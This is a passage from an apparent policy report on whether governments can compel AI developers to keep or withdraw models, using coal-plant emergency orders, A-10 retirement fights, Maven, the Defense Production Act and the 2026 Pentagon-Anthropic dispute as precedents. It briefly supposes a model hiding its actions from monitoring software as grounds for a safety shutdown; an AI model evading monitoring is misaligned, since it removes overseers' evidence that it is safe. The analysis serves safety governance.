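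Electricity customers will probably pay most of the cost. In 2025 FERC approved a way to spread it across the northern and central parts of MISO's territory, so people outside Michigan also pay. Minnesota and Illinois joined the legal challenge, and the Organization of MISO States, which represents the region's state regulators, also asked the Department of Energy to reconsider, according to the department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025).

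Consumers Energy was less combative, although the order had overturned its own plan. Its main concern at the appeals court was that a ruling should not stop it from recovering its extra costs. An AI developer might similarly have less reason to fight an order to keep a risky model running if the government covered the expense. The people exposed to the risk would then have to object for themselves.

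### What the court decided

In July 2025, Michigan, the other two states and a group of nonprofits asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to overturn the first order. They argued that section 202(c) was for imminent emergencies with no other solution. At the hearing in May 2026, the judges pressed both sides on how to define an energy emergency, according to Rives (2026).

On 11 September 2026 the three judges unanimously ruled against the department. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" and found no emergency within the meaning of the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the department had to identify a risk of substantial harm that called for immediate action by the department itself, because planning for enough electricity is largely the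 states' job. The department had instead relied on "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", without specifying how severe or likely the shortfall was, or when and where it might happen.

The plant stayed open. In October the department, with support from West Virginia and 12 other states, asked the court to reconsider, and on 13 November it issued its seventh order. Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026) noted that the ruling had struck down only the original order. On 8 December, Howland (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* that the court had rejected the department's attempt to reverse the ruling.

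### How a temporary order becomes a long one

Emergency orders lasting 90 days at a time have now delayed the plant's closure for a year and a half. Each renewal needs a new finding that an emergency exists, but the official who makes that finding also wants the plant to stay open. He does not need the agreement of the owner, the state regulator or the grid operator, all of whom had accepted the closure.

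Courts can correct this only slowly. The first order expired on 21 August 2025, and the judges struck it down more than a year later, when the sixth was already in force. Challengers must also contest the later orders separately. Michigan's attorney general wrote more than 90 pages asking the department to reconsider the fifth order, which was due to expire within three months (Nessel, 2026). The September ruling should make the later orders easier to overturn, since they rest on similar reasoning, but it did not by itself give the company a date on which it could close the plant.

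Other plants are in the same position. According to Utility Dive, the department had used these orders on six power stations with a total capacity of about 4,300 megawatts, and had let none of the orders lapse. ABC News lists coal plants in Indiana, Colorado, Florida and Washington state, and an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania.

Officials have linked the policy to AI only loosely. The department generally says it needs the plants because demand for electricity is rising. Particle.news' *D.C. Circuit Weighs Challenge to DOE Orders Keeping Michigan Coal Plant Running*, a summary by a news aggregator, attributes some of that demand to data centres and new factories. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* quotes Wright on the need "to build electricity in front of the AI demand", but he was speaking about energy policy in general. The first Campbell order was based on one summer's supply,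 so calling it an order to keep AI running would be an exaggeration.

An emergency law for AI models could allow a temporary order to be renewed indefinitely. Suppose a minister could order a developer to keep a model available for 90 days whenever hospitals might otherwise be in difficulty. If the hospitals made no preparations during those 90 days, they would be in the same difficulty at the end, and the minister could honestly make the same finding again. The law could limit this by allowing only one renewal without the legislature's consent, or by requiring progress on a fallback before each renewal.

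### Does any such duty cover AI?

No American law now requires an AI developer to get a regulator's permission before withdrawing a model. Nobody in government had to approve the retirement of GPT-4o, for example. A contract might promise a customer a notice period, but a developer that broke that promise would usually owe money rather than have to keep the model running.

Section 202(c) covers only electricity, so an energy secretary could use it to keep open a power station that supplies a data centre, but not to make anyone run a model there. The Defense Production Act is a more plausible basis for such an order because it is not limited to one industry.

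To create a duty like the one on gas pipelines, a legislature would have to pass a law with at least these parts:

1. A definition of the models or services it covers.
2. A ban on ending them without permission.
3. A regulator to decide, and a test for it to apply.
4. A way of paying the developer, because an order to run the model at a loss would invite a challenge based on *Brooks-Scanlon*.
5. Penalties for a developer that stops anyway.

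The effect of a similar law for AI would depend most on whether it covered individual models or only the essential function they serve. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act requires a company to get permission before abandoning either a service or the facilities that provide it. An AI law with the same wording could require permission to retire each model, which would be absurd in an industry that replaces its models several times a year. Lawmakers would more likely protect the essential function, in which case a developer would have to keep running a dangerous model only if it had no safer one to offer.

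People who want to treat AI or cloud computing as a utility are mostly worried about market power. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed utility-style rules for cloud companies and the developers of large models. Their main remedies include separating businesses with conflicts of interest and making dominant firms treat customers equally. An equal-treatment rule would apply to a developer that cut off one customer to help a rival, but it would not prevent the developer from withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone.

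Regulators can also give a service utility status without requiring the company to keep providing it. When the FCC classed broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, it chose not to apply the section 214 rule that companies must get permission before discontinuing service. A later FCC reversed the classification, and in 2025 a court rejected an attempt to restore it. The 2015 decision still shows that a company's duties depend on the specific rules applied to it, more than on whether it is called a utility.

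One existing form of utility status comes closer to restricting withdrawal. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the government designate payment and clearing systems as systemically important. Designated systems must give their supervisor 60 days' notice of changes that could materially affect their risks, and the supervisor can object. Rohit Chopra has suggested that the government could designate the big cloud companies as "systemically important utilities", which might bring similar rules. If so, ending a major AI service could count as a change that needs notice. But the Act lets a designated system make an urgent change immediately if that is necessary to keep operating safely, as long as it tells its supervisor within 24 hours.

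The European Union has taken almost the opposite approach to cloud computing. Its Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives customers the right to switch providers and generally requires the old provider to help them move within 30 days after a notice period. If customers can switch easily, there is less reason to require a provider to continue its service.

### Stopping a utility for safety

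In most regulated industries, permission to leave a market is separate from permission to stop for safety. A nuclear power station can take years to retire, but its operators can shut down a reactor at once if they think it is unsafe. Their licence also requires them to shut it down within a set time, often hours, if certain safety equipment fails and they cannot fix it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown that takes effect immediately and give the company a hearing afterwards. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut within 48 hours because of an error in a computer program that engineers had used to calculate whether pipes in the cooling systems would survive an earthquake. No pipe had broken and no earthquake was expected, but the NRC could no longer trust the calculation that was supposed to show the reactors were safe.

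The NRC's decision is a useful precedent for AI. If engineers found that a model had been hiding its actions from monitoring software, they would likewise have lost the evidence that it was safe, even if it had not yet hurt anyone, and they might be unable to estimate the chance of a disaster. The NRC accepted the loss of five reactors' output while engineers checked the pipes, rather than waiting for an earthquake to show whether they would hold.

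In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Neither of its two reactors restarted until 1989, so an emergency shutdown that takes a day to order can last two years.

Regulators can be this strict partly because the grid does not depend on any one reactor. Large reactors sometimes shut down automatically in seconds, so grid operators, who must maintain the electricity supply, keep enough generation in reserve to replace the largest single source they might lose. No one keeps a comparable reserve for a widely used AI model, so a power to order immediate safety stops would be much harder to use.

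The duty to serve can also conflict with a safety order. Section 202(c) gives a company legal protection if obeying an emergency order to run causes it to break environmental rules, so Congress has already put continuity of service ahead of other rules in some cases. A law that required AI developers to keep a service running would need to state plainly that a safety stop overrides that duty. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a serious danger might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving the model on until a regulator replied.

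## Why do armed forces keep weapons and computers they want to retire?

The US Air Force has been trying to retire its A-10 attack jets since 2014, but Congress has repeatedly stopped it from retiring them all, and it still has some. Congress did this even though the Air Force owns the aircraft and is part of the government, unlike Consumers Energy, the private company that a cabinet secretary stopped from closing its coal plant.

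### How Congress kept the A-10

The A-10 is a slow, heavily armoured jet from the 1970s that attacks targets close to friendly troops. In its budget request for fiscal 2015, the Air Force proposed retiring the whole fleet of about 280 and expected to save $4.2 billion over five years. It argued that other aircraft could do the job and that the A-10 would not survive against modern air defences. It also wanted the A-10's mechanics for the new F-35 fighter.

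| Fiscal year | What the Air Force wanted | What Congress decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Retire the whole fleet | Barred retirement, but let up to 36 aircraft move to backup status |
| 2016 | Retire the fleet in stages | Barred retirement and required at least 171 aircraft in combat units |
| 2017 | Start later and finish by 2022 | Barred retirement until Pentagon testers had compared the A-10 with the F-35 |
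| 2022 | Retire 42 | Refused |
| 2023 | Retire 21 | Agreed |
| 2026 | Retire all 162 that were left | Required at least 103 to stay |

Congress usually writes bans on retiring equipment as limits on spending. For example, *Requirements Relating to Divestment, Preservation, and Inventories of A–10 Aircraft* (Hamadeh, 2026) proposed that no fiscal 2027 money be spent on retiring or storing A-10s if that would leave too few to keep operating through 2030. Such a limit works because retiring an aircraft costs money, and officials may not spend money on something Congress has forbidden.

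Lawmakers also try to close loopholes. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress stops U.S. Air Force plan to retire A-10 Thunderbolt*, the 2026 law counted moving an aircraft to long-term storage or backup status as retiring it. The Air Force had to keep at least 93 of the 103 A-10s assigned to their main mission until 30 September 2026.

Members of Congress mostly defended the A-10 by arguing that troops on the ground would die if the Air Force retired it before having an equally good replacement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave them some support in 2016. It found that the Air Force had not set clear requirements for the A-10's missions and so had not fully identified what it would lose by retiring the plane.

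Local jobs also mattered. Senator John McCain, one of the A-10's strongest defenders, represented Arizona, where an air base in Tucson had a large force of the aircraft. Representative Abe Hamadeh, who wrote the 2026 amendment, is also from Arizona. It is hard to say how much each man was motivated by the base or by the troops, because both reasons led to the same vote.

The war with Iran in 2026 gave the A-10's defenders better evidence. Newdick (2026) reports in *Once An A-10 Defender, Senator Now Says It May Be Time* that A-10s attacked Iranian fast boats and supported the rescue of two American airmen. The Air Force now plans to keep about 54 of them into 2030. These missions show that the A-10 was still useful, but other aircraft might have done the same work, and the A-10 would still be vulnerable against a better-armed enemy.

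Support in Congress for keeping the A-10 may be weakening. Senator Joni Ernst, who had fought to keep the aircraft because she saw no system "ready to take its place", said in December that the country might no longer need it. The A-10 section in the House text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), calls only for an evaluation of moving some of the aircraft to another military department.

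Meanwhile, the Air Force has been dismantling the support the A-10 needs to fly. It has closed the dedicated maintenance depot, and its last class of new A-10 pilots graduated in April 2026. McKee (2026) reported in *A-10 extension won't save Arizona's Warthog mission, Air Force says* that most of the supporting infrastructure would disappear even though the aircraft was staying.

The same thing could happen to an AI model under a similar law. If Congress required a developer to keep an old model available, the developer could obey but move the engineers who monitored it to a newer product, leaving fewer people to watch the old one.

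### Minimum fleets and the replacement-first rule

Congress sets minimum numbers for many kinds of military equipment. For example, the Navy must have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Defense Bill, Congress Rejects Bid to Retire A-10s, F-15Es* reported that lawmakers were raising the minimum fleet of refuelling tankers in steps from 466 to 502. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the 2026 defence act, *The FY26 NDAA*, lists bans on retiring certain aircraft of six types. One of these bans prevents cuts to the fleet of RQ-4 surveillance drones until September 2030, according to FLYING's *A-10, Other Legacy Aircraft Provided New Lifeline*.

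Some limits on retirement end once a replacement is ready. The Air Force may not cut its fleet of E-3 radar aircraft below 16 unless it buys enough of the newer E-7 or gives Congress a plan for continuing the mission, according to The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025). The Pentagon had wanted to cancel the E-7 and rely on other aircraft and satellites, according to Air Force Times' *Some A-10 Warthogs may dodge retirement under proposed Senate bill* (2025). Without the option of submitting a plan, cancelling the E-7 could have forced the Pentagon to keep the E-3.

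The BRRRRT Act, a bill that Hamadeh introduced in July 2026, has a stricter rule. It would halt the A-10's retirement until a fully certified replacement is in operation (D'Urso, 2026, *‘BRRRRT Act’ Introduced in U.S. Congress*). But the Air Force had not yet identified a replacement (Scanlon, 2026, *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying*).

A replacement-first rule is reasonable when the old system is merely expensive, but it would be a bad rule for a dangerous AI model, because officials would have to leave the model running until somebody had built and certified another one. The E-3 rule is a better precedent because it lets the Air Force retire the aircraft if it can explain how the mission will continue, which protects the essential function.

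As with nuclear reactors, a ban on retirement still allows a safety stop. The Air Force can ground aircraft it is barred from retiring, because grounded aircraft stay in the fleet. In November 2007 an F-15 fighter broke apart in flight over Missouri, and the Air Force grounded its other F-15s while engineers looked for the cause. Many of the older ones stayed grounded for about two months, and Canadian fighters helped guard Alaska in the meantime.

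Withdrawing an AI model is the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft. A law that protected military AI systems from retirement could therefore still allow withdrawal, unless it defined retirement broadly enough to include suspension.

### Why old government computers survive

Until 2019 the US military used eight-inch floppy disks in its Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which passed messages to the units that operate nuclear missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft. The GAO reported in 2016 that the system ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s.

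The floppy disks stayed in use even though no senator was defending them. The system worked, and its age gave it some protection because hackers could not reach it over the internet. The Air Force eventually replaced the disks with solid-state storage, which was a much smaller job than replacing the whole system and removed the part that was hardest to defend in public.

Many civilian agencies have similar problems. In 2019 the GAO identified the ten federal systems that most needed modernising. They were between 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run and maintain. Seven of the ten agencies responsible had written plans to replace them, but only two of the plans covered everything the GAO considered essential, such as milestones and what to do with the old system.

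By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems. That July the GAO published a new list of 11 systems, of which eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. Much of that is ordinary upkeep, so the figure overstates the extra cost of running old systems.

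The causes are mainly technical. The Internal Revenue Service keeps taxpayers' accounts in a system from the 1960s, partly written in assembly language, which few programmers now learn. The people who wrote the original code have retired. Other programs have come to rely on the system over the decades, and there may be no complete record of these connections. Replacing the system during the tax-filing season would be reckless, and the work takes far longer than the gap between seasons. An agency can run the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one, but it has to pay for both.

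Politics still accounts for some of the delay in replacing old computers, because a new one that calculates the same tax bills wins few votes. But the tax agency already has permission to replace its system and would still need years to do it, whereas the Air Force could start sending its last A-10s to storage within weeks if Congress allowed it.

AI models are too new to have lost their experts in this way, but the software that people build around them could become hard to maintain as the people who wrote it leave. If an employee writes detailed instructions for a model in 2026 and leaves in 2028, by 2032 nobody might know why changing the model breaks the monthly accounts. According to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, already had more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents. Somebody would need to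 keep track of what those agents do and which models they use.

### Maven becomes a "program of record"

The Pentagon is now giving long-term status to an AI system, the Maven Smart System from the company Palantir. The software combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets, suggests which weapons could hit them and lets commanders order and follow a strike.

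On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) explains that such a programme has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Maven was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get".

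The status was still a plan when she said this. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) described it as something Feinberg had directed. Maven's funding was growing anyway. Officials raised the ceiling on the Pentagon's Maven contract with Palantir from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to widen access.

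Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of the units it covers. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status signals to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance. Every service would then have staff whose jobs depend on Maven.

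The Pentagon can still legally propose cancelling Maven despite its new status as a program of record, and the Army cancelled a new scout helicopter in 2024 after spending about $2 billion on it. But Congress would have to approve the budget, and members with Palantir offices or Maven training centres in their districts might object. If Congress then set a minimum number of users or commands for Maven, as it sets a minimum number of tankers, removing the system would be illegal.

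Feinberg's memo could also make a shutdown easier, because it calls for rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. It makes the Pentagon's research and engineering office the "authorizing official" for Maven, one of almost two dozen instructions described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Under Pentagon rules, an authorizing official decides whether a system may run on military networks and can withdraw that permission if the risk becomes unacceptable.

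So a Pentagon office already has the legal power to switch Maven off, but it is also helping to expand the system. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, the office's deputy head, said, "Everybody wants this". An official who has spent a year persuading commanders to adopt a system would find it hard to take it away from them.

### Replacing the model and keeping Maven

Maven has parts that engineers can replace separately, whereas an A-10 is one machine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Palantir's software connects Maven to a large language model, which answers questions and looks for patterns. Other AI models find objects in images. Removing the language model would therefore leave the map, the data feeds and the object detection in place.

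The comparison with aircraft looks too pessimistic, because a government doesn't need a factory to get another copy of a substitute model, and several companies sell suitable models. Palantir has said its software works with many models, although Maven was relying on Claude alone when the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal.

AI models are harder to replace on classified networks. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on a few other models. Engineers first had to fit each one into protected systems. The Pentagon can remove this practical obstacle by installing a second model before it needs one.

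Removing the whole platform would be much harder. In 2024, Maven took in data from 179 sources for the command responsible for the Middle East, and the number has grown since. CSIS also cites an assessment of Army exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, so the real reduction in staff may be smaller. But if the Pentagon cut its targeting staff by nearly that much, it would have to rebuild the staff as well as reinstall the old software to return to the old method.

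The old software may be disappearing too. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. If the Pentagon has shut down those systems, it has lost several possible fallbacks for Maven. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven has also spread from intelligence into logistics, military readiness and budgeting. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main platform for military command would "lock them in for a decade".

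Vincent quotes the Marine Corps describing Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Pentagon. This ownership should make it easier to move the data to another supplier, but it may not help much on the day of a shutdown, because the people who know how to run the platform work for Palantir.

### What secrecy hides

The number of A-10s the Air Force has and where it bases them are public, but it is much harder to find out how far the military relies on an AI model. When DefenseScoop asked whether the change in Maven's status could disrupt its use, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) describes an August order to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir services. The order did not identify the products, and much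 of the company's pricing and military work is reportedly classified.

Officials publish some figures, mostly favorable. Stanley has said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That shows heavy use, but not how many of those strikes commanders could have carried out without Maven, or how much the language model contributed. A spokesperson for the military's transport command called Maven one of several tools it uses, which suggests that dependence on Maven varies a lot between commands.

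Secrecy could distort a shutdown decision in either direction. Officials who wanted to keep a dangerous model could exaggerate the military harm of losing it, and a judge or civilian regulator would have trouble checking their claims. Officials outside the Pentagon might underestimate how much the military depends on the model and order its withdrawal, leaving a command without a tool it needed in combat.

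The A-10 dispute had a smaller version of this problem. Pentagon testers compared the A-10 with the F-35 in 2018 and 2019 but did not finish their report until 2022, and the Pentagon blacked out much of the version it later released. Members of Congress with security clearances could still read such evidence, and they could read evidence about Maven too. The Pentagon could run exercises with the language model switched off, then others with the whole platform off, and report the results to them in secret. Those results would be more useful than user numbers.

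## Can emergency powers force a developer to keep a model running?

American developers don't need permission to withdraw a dangerous model, but the president may be able to order them to keep supplying it. The most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has ruled on whether it could force a developer to supply a model.

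### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I is the part of the Act that compels companies. It gives the president two main powers, both set out in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*. He can require any company he finds capable of filling a defence order to accept it and put it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

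The government regularly uses priority orders, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that such an order would normally require an AI developer to serve the government first with the same product everyone else gets. The broader allocation powers are much less tested. Officials used them to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used them since the 1950s.

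Under the Commerce Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, a company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, depending on the order's rating, but may get as little as six hours in an emergency. It can refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for a service it doesn't perform. The department can override both exceptions.

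Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but its executives would probably take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under the rules, "national defence" includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that hospitals or power companies need the model, even if the armed forces don't. AI would not have to be a designated sector, because the rules define critical infrastructure by the harm that losing it would cause. Designation would still make the argument easier.

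The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this requirement as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute applies it only to civilian distribution of a "material". A developer ordered to keep serving every bank in the country would rely on this limit. The government would reply that the limit does not apply because a model running in the cloud is a service, not a material.

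The Act is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September moved its next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026; the clause appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump has used the Act for several purposes this year, most recently for oil, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*.

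A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. This restriction would have made the February threat harder to carry out, but presidents declare national emergencies fairly often.

### Ordering a company to keep selling a model

The government's case is strongest when a developer still sells the model and the Pentagon wants to keep buying it unchanged, because the developer could hardly claim that it does not supply the product.

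The developer's best reply would probably be that the buyer is rejecting its regular terms of sale, which is a ground for refusal. This argument would apply if the developer's standard contract lets it suspend any model for safety reasons and the buyer demands uninterrupted service. But the Commerce Department could override the refusal, or the government could use its allocation power, which lets the president set conditions.

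A priority order would not necessarily keep the model running for everyone. Agencies are not allowed to use these orders to get more than they need, so the developer could serve the Pentagon and withdraw the model from other customers. The Pentagon might not need an order to keep a copy running on its own network, if Anthropic's court declaration is right that company staff cannot switch that copy off. It would still need the company for updates and repairs.

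### Ordering a company to bring a model back

The law is less clear if the developer has already withdrawn the model because it is dangerous. The developer would argue that it no longer provides the service. It could also cite Baker's view that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs under the major questions doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague laws.

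The government also has some good arguments. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have long taken the broader view that the government can make companies supply unfamiliar products. The statute's test is whether a company is "capable" of filling the order, and a developer that still has the weights and enough chips probably is.

Another rule might help the government more. A company can refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept priority orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold. The rule could cover a developer that withdrew a model last month but still runs it for internal research. However, the drafters presumably had manufactured goods in mind, and a judge might refuse to apply the rule to a model withdrawn for safety.

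Deleting the weights would make the company incapable of complying, but it could look like a wilful breach if an order had already arrived.

Title I also excludes contracts of employment. The president could order a developer to run a model but could not use Title I to make an engineer stay. If the people who monitored the model resigned in protest, the company might have to run it with less supervision.

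A developer would also worry about lawsuits. The Act protects companies from damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this protection among the few provisions that do not expire. But the protection has gaps. Manufacturers that supplied the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act paid $180 million in 1984 to settle claims by Vietnam veterans, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse two of them.

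### Ordering a company to change a model

The government could demand that a developer drop the limits in its contract or that it retrain the model. Dropping contractual limits leaves the weights unchanged, so the government could argue that it is asking for the same product on different terms. The developer could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

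Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but judges have resisted similar demands. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. But the FBI was relying on an older and vaguer law, so the government would have a better argument under the Act.

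The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that training shapes how the whole model behaves, so removing its safeguards would produce a fundamentally different system. That may overstate the point. They also mention that Anthropic had already adapted a less restricted version, Claude Gov, for national-security customers. A developer that customises its models will find it harder to claim that every change makes a new product.

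### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Judges now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

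A president using the Defense Production Act would be in a stronger legal position than Truman, who did not rely on it. But an order that went beyond the Act would need some other legal authority, which is hard to find after *Youngstown*. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the president probably could not use the Act to seize a model's weights. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it applies to "articles or materials", which may not include a model.

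The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. After the government took over the Pewee coal company's mine during a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made it pay for some of the operating losses. A developer could likewise claim compensation for the use of its chips and weights if the government had not paid enough for them. But the Court held in 2019 that judges should not block a taking when the owner can get compensation later. The clause therefore makes it more expensive for the government to order a developer to keep a model running, but usually doesn't prevent the order.

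The First Amendment is most relevant to orders to retrain a model. If choosing a model's values is expression, forcing a developer to remove them might be compelled speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. An order to keep serving an unchanged model is easier to defend. In 2006 the Court upheld a law that made universities give military recruiters equal access or lose federal funding, mainly because the law regulated conduct rather than speech.

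These constitutional arguments depend little on whether the model is dangerous. The developer's safety evidence would matter more to a judge deciding whether to suspend the order during the case.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security.

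Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* quotes a defence official who said on Wednesday that Hegseth would "not hesitate" to use the Act. On Thursday the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday, but he mentioned only the label and the end of the partnership, not the Act.

Parnell said the Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful purposes and had no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, worried that the model might figure out what troops were doing during a mission and stop working. "That's a risk I cannot take," he said. Lee and colleagues see a serious principle behind the Pentagon's position, that the military should be controlled by Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not by a software contract.

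Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions but refused to drop the two limits. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

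He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026) agreed, and suggested that officials probably believed neither claim and were bargaining. The threats don't fully contradict each other, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But in court the government would have had to explain why national defence required a product from a company it called a security risk.

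Anthropic told Fortune that contract wording it had received overnight made "virtually no progress" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). On Friday, 27 February, Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hegseth allowed a six-month transition in which Anthropic would keep serving the military. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act.

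This dispute was over limits on use, so it is only indirect evidence about a safety shutdown. Anthropic was not trying to withdraw Claude, and Amodei offered to keep it available for as long as required during a move to another supplier. If he had reported that Claude was hiding its actions, the Pentagon might have wanted to remove it sooner than he did. Still, officials were prepared to threaten compulsion over contract terms, and Michael's complaint about a tool that stops during a mission would also apply to a safety withdrawal.

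Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not give in, but a smaller company with fewer other customers might have.

### Emergency powers in Australia and Britain

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives ministers more explicit powers over individual systems. A minister can direct the owner or operator of a critical asset to do or refrain from doing something when there is a security risk that other laws cannot deal with. The domestic intelligence agency must first issue an adverse security assessment.

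After a serious incident, the Australian government can also order a company to take particular actions, normally for up to 20 days. If the company is unwilling or unable to respond to a cyber attack or similar incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, can alter or disconnect computers itself, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. A model breaking into other systems might count as a cyber incident, but a model misleading its users without exceeding its permissions might not.

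Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. These regulations can require people to perform functions, prohibit activities, and requisition or destroy property. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

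| Power | Could it keep a service on? | Could it turn one off? | Does it depend on prior designation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act, Title I | Probably, if the company still sells it | Perhaps indirectly, by allocating its chips to other work | No |
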